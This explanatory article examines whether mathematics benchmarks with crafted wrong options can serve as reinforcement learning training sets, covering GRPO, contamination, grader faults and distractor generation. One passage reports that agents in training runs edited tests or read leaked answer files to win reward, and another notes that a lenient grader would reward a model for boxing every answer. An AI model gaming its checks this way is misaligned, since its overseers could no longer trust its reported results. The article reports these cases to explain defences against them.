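# Training language models on hard mathematics benchmarks: can they learn to resist crafted wrong answers?

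## What are benchmarks, distractors and reinforcement learning?

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does mathematics. The questions come with reference answers and a grading rule, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts automatically. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, requires tasks and an automatic way to tell success from failure. A benchmark provides both, so developers can also train a model on its questions.

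Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, and their makers design each wrong option to catch a particular mistake. Training on such questions might teach a model to recognize plausible errors, but it might teach little beyond how to score well on that sort of question.

### Questions and wrong options

A benchmark item is one question of a test suite, with its reference answer and the rule for grading it. In the open-answer format, the model produces the answer itself. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, uses this format. Every final answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, and *First Proof* (2026), a paper from a project that collects research problems, points out that this makes the problems easy to grade by machine and suitable for reinforcement learning. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one answer from a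 list of options.

A distractor is a wrong option that looks right to someone who makes a particular error. For example, the derivative of x² sin x is 2x sin x + x² cos x. The option 2x cos x is a distractor because a person would get it by differentiating the two factors separately and multiplying the results, whereas no likely error leads to 7.

*LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with research mathematics. It turns each theorem it takes from newly published papers into a question with five options. According to the project's website (*LiveMathematicianBench*, 2026), one option is correct, one is true but weaker than the theorem, and three are false. Random guessing scores 20%. The best model in the April 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 43.5%, about what a model would score if it knew 29% of the answers and guessed the rest at random.

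### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking the answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, call it the central method for turning a language model into a reasoning model once its initial training on text is over. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, walks through the loop, which in outline goes like this:

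1. The training program draws a question and has the model attempt it several times. Each complete attempt, with its reasoning and its final answer, is a rollout. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
2. A verifier, the program or model that checks the answer, gives each rollout a reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts on the same question.
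4. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. Words from above-average rollouts become more likely and words from below-average rollouts less likely. A cap, typically around 20% per word, limits how much one batch can change these probabilities.

The adjusted model produces the next batch of rollouts, and the loop starts again.

For multiple-choice items, the verifier only checks which option the model chose. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. Every word of a rollout also gets the same credit, so a rollout that makes two mistakes and still reaches the correct option gets the same reward as a flawless one. Guo and colleagues call this a spurious reward. Other verifiers can check the reasoning too. If a proof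 is written in Lean, a computer can check each step and reject the proof if any step is invalid, but very few benchmarks require Lean proofs.

### How the comparison works

"Better than average" needs an average. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict what reward to expect on each question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the average from the rollouts themselves. Each rollout gets an advantage:

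advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. Because all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, the comparison accounts for difficulty. A correct answer gets a larger advantage on a hard question, where most of the other rollouts fail, than on an easy one.

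Suppose a small model tries the derivative question eight times. Two rollouts are right and six are wrong, most of them with the answer 2x cos x. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Because right rollouts are rarer here, each is reinforced more strongly than each wrong one is discouraged, and the advantages sum to zero over the group. A rollout that ends in the distractor gets the same −0.58 as one with a sign error. Since the reward doesn't distinguish between mistakes, a distractor can affect training only by changing which rollouts fail.

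Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the formula does for any number of right answers. They proved that the update from one question points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, and that its strength is the group's standard deviation. (The proof covers a fresh batch of rollouts and leaves out the cap and other safeguards.) For groups of eight the numbers are these:

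| Right rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The top and bottom rows matter in practice because the model learns nothing when all eight rollouts are wrong or all eight are right. Every reward then equals the mean (0 if all are wrong, 1 if all are right), so the top of the fraction is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

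How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's rollouts on a question that get the right answer. With a pass rate p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 66% for a question the model solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of the problems would give no update at a group size of eight. Even with 64 rollouts per question, 17% would give none. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling more questions than it needs and discarding the unanimous groups.

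The strongest models of late 2026 would produce both kinds of unanimous group, all-right and all-wrong. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Training it on those questions would yield mostly all-right groups. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures that were still open in August, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four models resolved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

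Researchers who study training with distractors work with much weaker models. Guo and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues, who add misleading hints to problems, trained models of 4 to 30 billion. Models of that size get hard questions right some of the time, which gives GRPO the mix of right and wrong answers it needs to learn. Results from these models may not carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra.

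### Items inside and outside the training set

Training items are the questions whose rewards determine the model's updates. Held-out items are questions that the trainers exclude from training so they can measure its effect. A rising score on the training items is weak evidence of general improvement, since a model that sees the same question hundreds of times can memorize the answer.

FrontierMath has a real split of this kind. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and the research group Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two sets for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out problems, the reverse of what one would expect if access had helped. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out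 ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Twenty problems are too few to settle much, since each one changes the score by five percentage points, and having access to a problem is not the same as training on it.

Held-out items can also give misleading results when they come from the same source as the training items. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a multiple-choice benchmark with 35 questions for tuning a system and 124 for testing it. In 21 of the tuning questions and 53 of the test questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option that said this was the right answer every time. Three automatic systems for improving the prompts and code around a model all found the pattern. A model that follows it will do better on questions it has never seen, without doing any mathematics. Those systems did not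 change the model's weights, but a reward of 1 for picking that option would adjust the weights to make the model follow the same pattern.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a solution that it seems to derive. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, treat contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the training data contains the full solution. Nearer the other, the model recombines published results and techniques, as much good research does. Some cases are hard to place. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

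Benchmark makers have several defences against contamination. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private. He and colleagues use only papers that appeared after a model's training data ends, and Adamczewski and Bloom use problems that nobody had solved. The last two defences become less reliable over time, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data. Epoch AI suggests dropping each conjecture from the comparison once its solution predates the end of a model's training data. MathArena, a platform that tests models on competition problems, has gone further by retiring entire benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists a series of benchmarks that MathArena retired within about a year because models had saturated them and contamination was a concern.

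Deliberately training a model on benchmark questions contaminates them. The model's score on those questions afterwards shows how well the training worked, but evidence of ability has to come from other questions.

The question about distractors therefore has two parts. The first is whether training on items with distractors raises the score on similar items. The second is whether it builds a skill that transfers to other problems, such as open-answer ones, where the model has to avoid the tempting mistake without seeing it listed.

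Improving on the benchmarks used in training does not guarantee improvement elsewhere, and even a gain elsewhere needs interpreting. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to two open-answer benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that was not used in the reinforcement learning. But when the researchers drew many answers to each GSM8K and MATH question, they found that training had made the majority answer right more often without improving the chance that at least one answer was right. Their explanation was that the model had gained no fundamental ability, but gave the right answers it could already reach more often. Similarly, a model that avoids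 the wrong answer 2x cos x in two attempts out of eight could learn to avoid it in all eight without learning anything new about derivatives, which may be enough for someone who only wants fewer wrong answers.

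## Why can a benchmark also serve as a training environment?

A benchmark and a training environment both consist of a set of tasks, a harness (the program in which the model attempts them) and a scoring rule. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes open tools for training language models, says in its documentation that reinforcement learning environments and evaluations of AI agents "are basically the same thing". On this view, the two differ only in how the scores are used. An evaluation reports the average score, while training converts the scores into advantages and uses those to update the model's weights.

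This describes the software correctly, but a particular benchmark may not be worth training on, because training has requirements for the questions and the grader that a single evaluation does not.

### One package for both uses

Prime Intellect built the idea into a software library, verifiers. Prime Intellect's July 2026 post, *verifiers v1*, divides an environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime. The taskset holds the questions and the code that scores answers, and the runtime is the machine or sandbox where the model works. The post's example is a taskset of 100 addition problems, such as 7 + 7. Each problem stores its answer, and the scoring function returns 1 if the model's last reply matches that answer exactly and 0 otherwise. A developer can run these problems with a bare model or a full coding agent, and can configure them the same way for evaluation and training.

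Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public registry where anyone can share such packages. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* highlighted early examples, including the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reports that by July 2026 the company had put about 365,000 tasks in programming, terminal use and web search into one format. The company's version of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks, has the same format and scoring setup as training collections of about 14,000 tasks.

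The company itself has used the library for both purposes. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a 106-billion-parameter model on environments built with verifiers, then scored it and its competitors with implementations from the Hub. Other toolmakers use the same design. Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* describes one class of program that defines the tasks and scores the output for both training and benchmarking. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments* lists olympiad benchmarks next to the graders that come with them.

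*Own Your Intelligence*, a marketing page from Prime Intellect, says that turning an evaluation into a training run takes one command. The company offers hosted training, so it benefits when people do this.

### How many questions does training need?

Hard benchmarks tend to be small because specialists have to write and check each question. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, while SWE-smith, a training collection made by planting bugs in working programs, has 83,519 in Prime Intellect's version. Mathematics has a similar gap. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) used training collections of 5,399 and 6,702 hard problems, and one of its tests was the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 48 problems.

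Experiments with tiny training sets suggest that a model can learn more from so few items than just their answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single well-chosen problem. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, gave 35.9%. Two problems gave 36.6%, and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark gave 36.7%. The model soon solved its one training problem almost every time, yet overfitting set in only after about 1,400 training steps.

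A follow-up from February 2026, *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, compared training sets of 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems and also concluded that a small subset is enough. But it used the same model, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for others. Qwen2.5-Math may be an unusually favourable case. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) note in *MATH-Beyond* that the pretraining data for that family of models already included NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems.

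One problem cannot contain all the mathematics tested by six benchmarks, so the training probably made the model more reliable at using methods it already had. *DeepSeekMath* explains its own gains the same way. A benchmark of 48 questions may therefore be large enough to raise a score when used for training. But a higher score would be poor evidence that the model had learned anything from those particular questions or their distractors, because training on one ordinary problem might have raised it nearly as much.

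Training on larger sets can also stop improving a model. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 tool-use environments. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and stayed in that range, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The reward on the training tasks kept rising, so anyone watching only that reward would have thought the model was still improving.

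### Questions the model sometimes solves

GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group. On an open-answer item with pass rate p, the share of groups of G rollouts that do give a signal is what remains after the all-right and all-wrong ones:

share = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
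| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

At a pass rate of 1% and eight rollouts, only about one group in thirteen teaches the model anything. Larger groups raise the share but don't make the training cheaper. A group with a signal costs about 104 rollouts on average at a group size of 8, and about 135 at a group size of 64. Either way, the program has to wait for a right answer, which takes about 1/p attempts. (On multiple-choice items lucky guesses raise p, so more groups give a signal even though the model knows no more.)

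Developers therefore choose training items by pass rate. Senghaas and colleagues sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools during training, and dropped those the model always solved or always failed. Most environments in *LegoEnv* were ones that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who wanted a hard benchmark, rejected Big-Math as a source because its makers had designed it to be solvable so that it would suit GRPO.

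A problem that is useful for training one model may not be useful for another. Kazakov and Javat applied the same kind of GRPO training to three 8-billion-parameter models, using their set of 5,399 hard problems. Qwen 3 reached 84.0% on that benchmark, but Llama 3.1 reached only 3.9% and Apertus 3.5%. They suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, since Qwen 3 was pretrained on more than twice as much text as either of the others. The gap could also arise if Llama 3.1 and Apertus produced too few right answers for the training to reinforce.

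Even on a suitable set, the gains are uneven. Qin, Park and colleagues (*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, 2025) trained small Qwen models on MATH and compared the pass rate on each problem before and after. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass rates on training problems rose most, by about 45 percentage points, where they had started at around 40%. On test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, where the pass rate had started at around 60% and a majority vote over several attempts would already have found the right answer. Of the problems the model had never solved before training, it solved two in the training sample afterward and none in the test set.

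Kazakov and Javat cite evidence that GRPO benefits most from examples that are hard for the base model. This is compatible with Qin and colleagues' result, because an item can be useful for training even if its own pass rate doesn't rise the most. The model still has to solve the item sometimes.

### Questions the model never solves

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) selected 738 hard mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. They trained that model and an 8-billion-parameter one on these problems in several ways, then tested both on other problems. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the 2025 AIME and on HMMT, a harder student competition.

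| Training method | AIME, 4B | AIME, 8B | HMMT, 4B | HMMT, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 66.9 | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 50.3 | 66.9 | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.1 | 65.3 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 68.3 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| OPSD | 51.5 | 69.7 | 33.0 | 45.5 |
| DistIL | 55.3 | 71.1 | 33.0 | 46.4 |

GRPO did not change either model, as the formula predicts for a pass rate of zero. This is less expected for the 8B model, because the problems were selected based on the 4B model's failures.

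The last three methods use the reference solutions to get around the missing reward. In DistIL, which Agrawal and colleagues propose, one copy of the model acts as a teacher and has the solution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, attempts the problem without it. At each word of the student's attempt, the training program moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. The student can learn even when its final answer is wrong, because the training signal comes from comparing its probabilities with the teacher's.

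SDPO and OPSD use the same arrangement but measure the distance between the student and teacher copies differently. Agrawal and colleagues prove that SDPO's measure can make the student worse even when the teacher is better. If the student gives a mediocre answer more often than the teacher does, the update makes that answer less likely, and some of the freed probability can go to a bad answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the solutions, lowered every score in the table. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

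DistIL's gains are modest. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so five points amount to one or two more problems solved in an average attempt. But the experiment shows that the three-part description of an environment leaves out worked solutions, which these methods need to teach a model from problems it never solves. A benchmark that stores only a final integer or option letter doesn't contain them.

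*MATH-Beyond* addresses a related question about models that have already had such training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 53,682 competition problems and kept self-contained ones with integer answers. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts and sampled from the rest. To guard against wrong reference answers, they kept only problems that at least one of two stronger models answered correctly. Then 21 smaller models attempted each problem 1,024 times. At least one model failed every attempt on 181 of the problems, and all 11 base models (the ones researchers usually start from) failed every attempt on 41.

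Many of these problems are not especially hard for people. One of the 41 is the letter puzzle PURPLE − COMET = TEAM, in which each letter represents a different digit and TEAM is 6852.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then gave models that other groups had trained from these base models 1,024 attempts at the problems their own base model had failed. Three small models trained by reinforcement learning solved between 5% and 10% of these problems, and a larger one solved 21%. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's long worked solutions solved 59% and 66%. The training setups differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the 738-problem experiment.

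The lowest figures may not reflect any new ability. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.1% has a 36% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. The unchanged base model would solve some of these problems if given another 1,024 attempts, and the 5% result is small enough that this could account for much of it.

### How training strains the grader

While building the benchmark, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which common verifiers misjudge answers. Some read only the first boxed number, so they miss a later correction from 20 to 25. A verifier may also pick up an intermediate result, or let a wrong number at the end override a right one. Some mark "5, 3, 4" wrong because the reference has "3, 4, 5", even when the order doesn't matter. Others accept only one value when the answer is "5 or 13", or reject a correct number because "Answer:" doesn't come before it. The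 seventh fault is rejecting "C" as the answer to a multiple-choice question because the reference reads "C)1000". All eight grading tools they examined had this fault, so they removed multiple-choice questions from the benchmark.

When a verifier rejects correct answers, an evaluation score comes out somewhat too low. In training, the same fault also penalizes correct reasoning. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct and the verifier rejects one of them, the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so the update makes its correct reasoning less likely.

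Undeserved rewards do more damage, especially on hard items. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers adds at most one percentage point to an evaluation score. But in training, if the model's true pass rate is also 1%, about half of the rewards go to wrong answers. At a true pass rate of 0.1%, about ten in eleven do. The model then learns mainly from the verifier's mistakes and will produce more of whatever triggers them.

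A fix that works for evaluation can create this problem. For example, a grader can accept a rollout if any of its boxed answers is correct, so that a late mistake doesn't override a right answer. An ordinary model gains little from this rule during evaluation, but training with it would reward a model for boxing every answer it can think of.

Prime Intellect reports that models have exploited the grading in its training runs. An agent works in the same sandbox as the grading files, and under training pressure it eventually finds a test it can edit or a file that leaks the expected answer. The company therefore hides grading material until the model has finished. For many of its software tasks, it also checks that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. These checks and related filters cut one collection from 4,703 tasks to 2,232. They can't catch a test that rejects a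 different but equally correct solution, because the reference solution passes its own test by design. These tasks already had a scoring rule and still needed all this work, so "basically the same thing" seems to understate the job of converting them.

*PRIME* (2026), which tests verifiers on mathematics and engineering problems, suggests how much the quality of the verifier matters. Training with rewards from the most accurate verifier raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.8% to 47.1%, while two weaker verifiers raised it to only 40.7% and 42.2%. Across the verifiers chosen for the experiment, accuracy on *PRIME* accounted for 92% of the variation in the model's final score. All three verifiers produced large gains, so an imperfect one is still usable, at least when the training problems aren't too hard for the model.

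The cases a benchmark leaves out also affect what a model learns from it. *LegoEnv* reports that after supervised training on tasks that always required an action, models became five to eight points worse at recognizing requests they should decline. A multiple-choice set in which one option is always right has a similar gap, because it never rewards a model for noticing that every option is wrong.

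### Training on old benchmarks

Training on a benchmark contaminates it, and holding out some of the questions may offer less protection than it seems to. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training on benchmarks' training sets gave nearly the same test performance as training on the test questions themselves. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks are inadequate, though it could also mean that the models generalized very well. If the training and test questions are too much alike, a good score on the held-out questions is little evidence of how well a model would do on other kinds of problems.

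Developers lose less by training on an old benchmark that newer ones have replaced. If the leading models all score close to 100% on it, it is no longer useful for comparing them. Its questions and grader already exist, and years of use have usually exposed some of the errors in them. Mathematics competitions are well suited to this use because they produce new problems every year, so developers can train on past papers and test on the latest one. Some already train on past papers. DeepScaleR, one of the two collections behind *MATH-Beyond*, draws on old AIME and AMC problems.

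The drawback is that researchers usually retire benchmarks because strong models solve them, and a question with a pass rate of 99% gives as little training signal as one with a pass rate of 1%. A weaker model might learn more, provided it solves some of the questions. Old benchmarks are therefore mainly useful for bringing smaller models closer to the strongest ones. Other researchers may still use a retired benchmark to compare small models, and their comparisons will be misleading if a developer has trained on it without saying so.

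A replacement benchmark can also resemble the old one too closely. If the same procedure generates both sets of questions, a giveaway pattern in the answer options, like the one *Harness-Delta Attribution* describes, will carry over to the new set.

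## How are wrong options for hard mathematics made?

A strong distractor is the answer that a specific, tempting error produces, so whoever writes it has to know where solvers go wrong. Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 6 or 15. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 66 multiples of 15, which makes 232. The 33 multiples of 30 belong to both groups, so the answer is 232 − 33 = 199. Three errors lead to other believable numbers:

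| Option | Error that produces it |
|---|---|
| 232 | Forgetting the overlap, so that multiples of 30 count twice |
| 221 | Taking the overlap to be the multiples of 6 × 15 = 90, of which there are 11 |
| 166 | Counting numbers divisible by exactly one of the two, which removes the overlap twice |

Wrong options such as 3 or 5000 would make the question test almost nothing, because they are easy to reject without doing any mathematics. 3 is too small because 6, 12, 15 and 18 already make four, and 5000 is too large because the range contains only 1000 integers.

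Even a well-chosen distractor doesn't always show which error a solver made. There are also 166 multiples of 6, so a solver who overlooks the words "or 15" picks the same option as one who misreads "or".

Guo and colleagues turn the idea of a strong distractor into a measurement. They have a model answer a question many times and count how its wrong answers are spread:

strength = times the model picks this distractor ÷ times it picks any wrong option

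If a model errs 20 times and picks 232 in 12 of them, 232 has a strength of 0.6. Its strength would be much lower for a model that always accounts for the overlap. Strength also depends on the other wrong options. If they were 3 and 5000, 232 would account for nearly all the wrong answers and have a strength close to 1, even though it would be no more tempting. Because strength is measured only over errors, a model may rarely pick even a strong distractor.

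### From a new theorem to five options

For LiveMathematicianBench, He and colleagues took their wrong answers from proofs, because there are no records of students misunderstanding research published only last month. Their software downloads new mathematics papers, finds the main theorem in each introduction and collects the definitions a reader needs. A language model then writes a proof sketch (a short outline of the argument) and sorts the theorem into one of 13 logical forms, such as "A implies B" or "exactly one x has property P".

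The type determines the wording of the question. For an implication, the question states the assumptions and asks for the strongest conclusion that follows. Without the word "strongest", several answers would be right, because every theorem has weaker consequences that are also true.

Next, a model receives the theorem, the sketch, the question and the correct option, and writes the weaker true option and the three false ones. The model is prompted to find the steps the proof depends on and change something that one of them guarantees, such as the range of a parameter or the order of "for every" and "there exists". Each of these four options should differ from the correct one in only one or two places, and the false ones should match the correct option in length and technical density. A second pass rewrites any option that a reader could reject at a glance.

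One example in the paper uses a theorem from knot theory that gives a lower bound for c, the smallest number of crossings in any drawing of a knot on a given surface. The bound uses t, a measure of the knot's complexity, and δ, a number that depends on the surface.

| Option | Status in the benchmark | Change from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 2(t − δ) + 1 | Correct | None |
| c ≥ 2(t − δ) | True but weaker | Drops the 1 |
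| c ≥ 2(t − δ) + 2 | False | Raises the 1 to 2 |
| c ≥ 2(t − δ + 1) + 1 | False | Adds 1 inside the bracket |
| c ≥ 2t − δ + 1 | False | Doubles t but not δ |

The last option comes from a common mistake, multiplying only the first term in a bracket. The others are close to the correct answer, but it's hard to name a reasoning error that would produce them.

The pipeline then discards questions as too easy if a model answers them correctly without seeing the options. For each remaining theorem, it prepares two sets of distractors, gives both versions of the question to a frontier model, and keeps one that the model got wrong. If the model answers both correctly, the pipeline discards the theorem. This left 177 questions from papers dated November 2025 to February 2026, and human reviewers checked them all. The published scores are low partly because of this selection, so they don't show how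 often a model would correctly answer a question about a new theorem picked at random.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

A solver can use the list of options as candidates to test, for example by putting each number into an equation to see which satisfies it. To prevent this, He and colleagues made a substitution-resistant version of some questions. They replaced the theorem in the options with a statement that one of the other options is correct, but that a stronger result can be proven.

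Suppose the divisibility question asked for the strongest true lower bound on the count, and the options were "at least 199", "at least 150", "at least 205", "at least 221" and "at least 232". A solver could test each bound and choose the highest that holds. The substitution-resistant version omits "at least 199", so the solver has to see that "at least 150" is true and also that a stronger bound exists, although no option states it.

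The benchmark has 92 questions in the original form and 85 in the substitution-resistant form. The best two models also attempted them with the proof sketch as a hint. The table shows their accuracy. Random guessing would give 20%.

| Model | Original form | Substitution-resistant | All 177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 | 17.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with sketch | 79.3 | 32.9 | 57.1 |
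| GPT-5.4, high effort | 52.2 | 30.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort, with sketch | 69.6 | 36.5 | 53.7 |

The other models scored lower overall, from 35.6% for Qwen3.5-397B down to 22.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. Newer models still get many of the benchmark's questions wrong. In November, *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported 52.2% for GPT-5.6-sol and 40.1% for Sonnet 5 on 124 of its questions.

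He and colleagues take the drop between the two forms as a sign that models rely heavily on substitution. Gemini's 17.6% is 15 right answers out of 85, when guessing would give 17 on average. That doesn't mean Gemini was guessing, because a model that reliably found the weaker true statement and stopped there would score zero despite having done part of the work. The two forms also use different theorems, so the comparison isn't matched, but that alone can't explain a gap of 50 points. *Harness-Delta Attribution* later found that the substitute option is the right answer wherever it appears, which makes the test weaker.

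The gains from the proof sketch may come partly from the sketch revealing the exact detail that a distractor changed. The same sketch guided the writing of the distractors, and the prompt asked for false options that are very hard to rule out without it. Similar caution therefore applies to He and colleagues' reading of the gains as evidence that models can use a high-level proof strategy.

### Errors from students, models and rules

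Records of real mistakes exist for school mathematics. *DiVERT* (2024) used 1,434 multiple-choice questions that hundreds of thousands of students had answered. One model learns to describe the error behind a wrong option, and another turns a question and an error description into a wrong answer. *LookAlike* (2025) divides the task the same way. The same error description can be applied to new questions. For example, when counting multiples up to 1,000, "forgets the overlap" gives 232 for multiples of 6 or 15, and 350 instead of 300 for multiples of 4 or 10.

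Such records are scarce. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) points out that collecting them requires consent, anonymization and expert labelling, and that existing collections rarely explain why an answer was wrong.

Asking a language model to write the wrong options is much cheaper. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a prompt that turns problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME into multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives GPT-4.1 the problem and its answer, and tells it to reason about misleading alternatives and then write four. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) found that models are good at producing wrong answers that make mathematical sense, but often miss the errors students actually make.

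More recent work supports this. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) had models predict which distractor students had picked most often. With two distractors, the best model was right 65.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With three, it was right 50.3% of the time, against 33.3%, and with four, only one model did as well as guessing. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play students of different abilities. The simulated classes predicted question difficulty quite well, but their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, modestly better than chance. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), distractors from different models resembled each other more than they resembled those written by people.

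This mismatch may not matter much for training a language model, because the options have to mislead the model rather than a school student. The model's own mistakes are then the obvious source of wrong options. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) converts GSM8K to multiple choice by collecting a model's wrong answers to each problem and using the three most frequent as distractors. Guo and colleagues go further and regenerate weak options over several rounds while preparing the training data.

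Using a model's own errors as wrong options also has limits. A model that nearly always solves a problem may not produce three different wrong answers. It may also be less likely to choose an error it made when working alone once the right answer is listed next to it, so how often an error appears in open answers is only a rough guide to how well it works as a distractor.

One can also ask a model for a particular kind of error, but it doesn't always produce one. Yang and Li gave GPT-5 twenty questions about theorems, each with its correct answer, and requested five kinds of mistake for every question, from a careless slip to a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together. Human inspection found that 18 of the 100 results did not show the requested kind of mistake, including 10 of the 20 that were meant to show the last kind. When GPT-5 judged the results, it reported only 8 mismatches,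 so automatic checking would probably have missed many of them.

Applying rules is the oldest way to make wrong options, and it is still useful. *Math Multiple Choice Question Solving and Distractor Generation with Attentional GRU Networks* (Dave, Bakes and colleagues) lists rules that imitate common mistakes by changing a sign, dropping a term or reversing the range of a solution. For the inequality 3 − 2x ≤ 7, whose solution is x ≥ −2, changing the sign of the x term gives x ≤ 2. Reversing the range gives x ≤ −2, which is what someone gets by dividing by a negative number and forgetting to reverse the inequality. A program can apply such rules to any number of problems, as long as they all have the same form.

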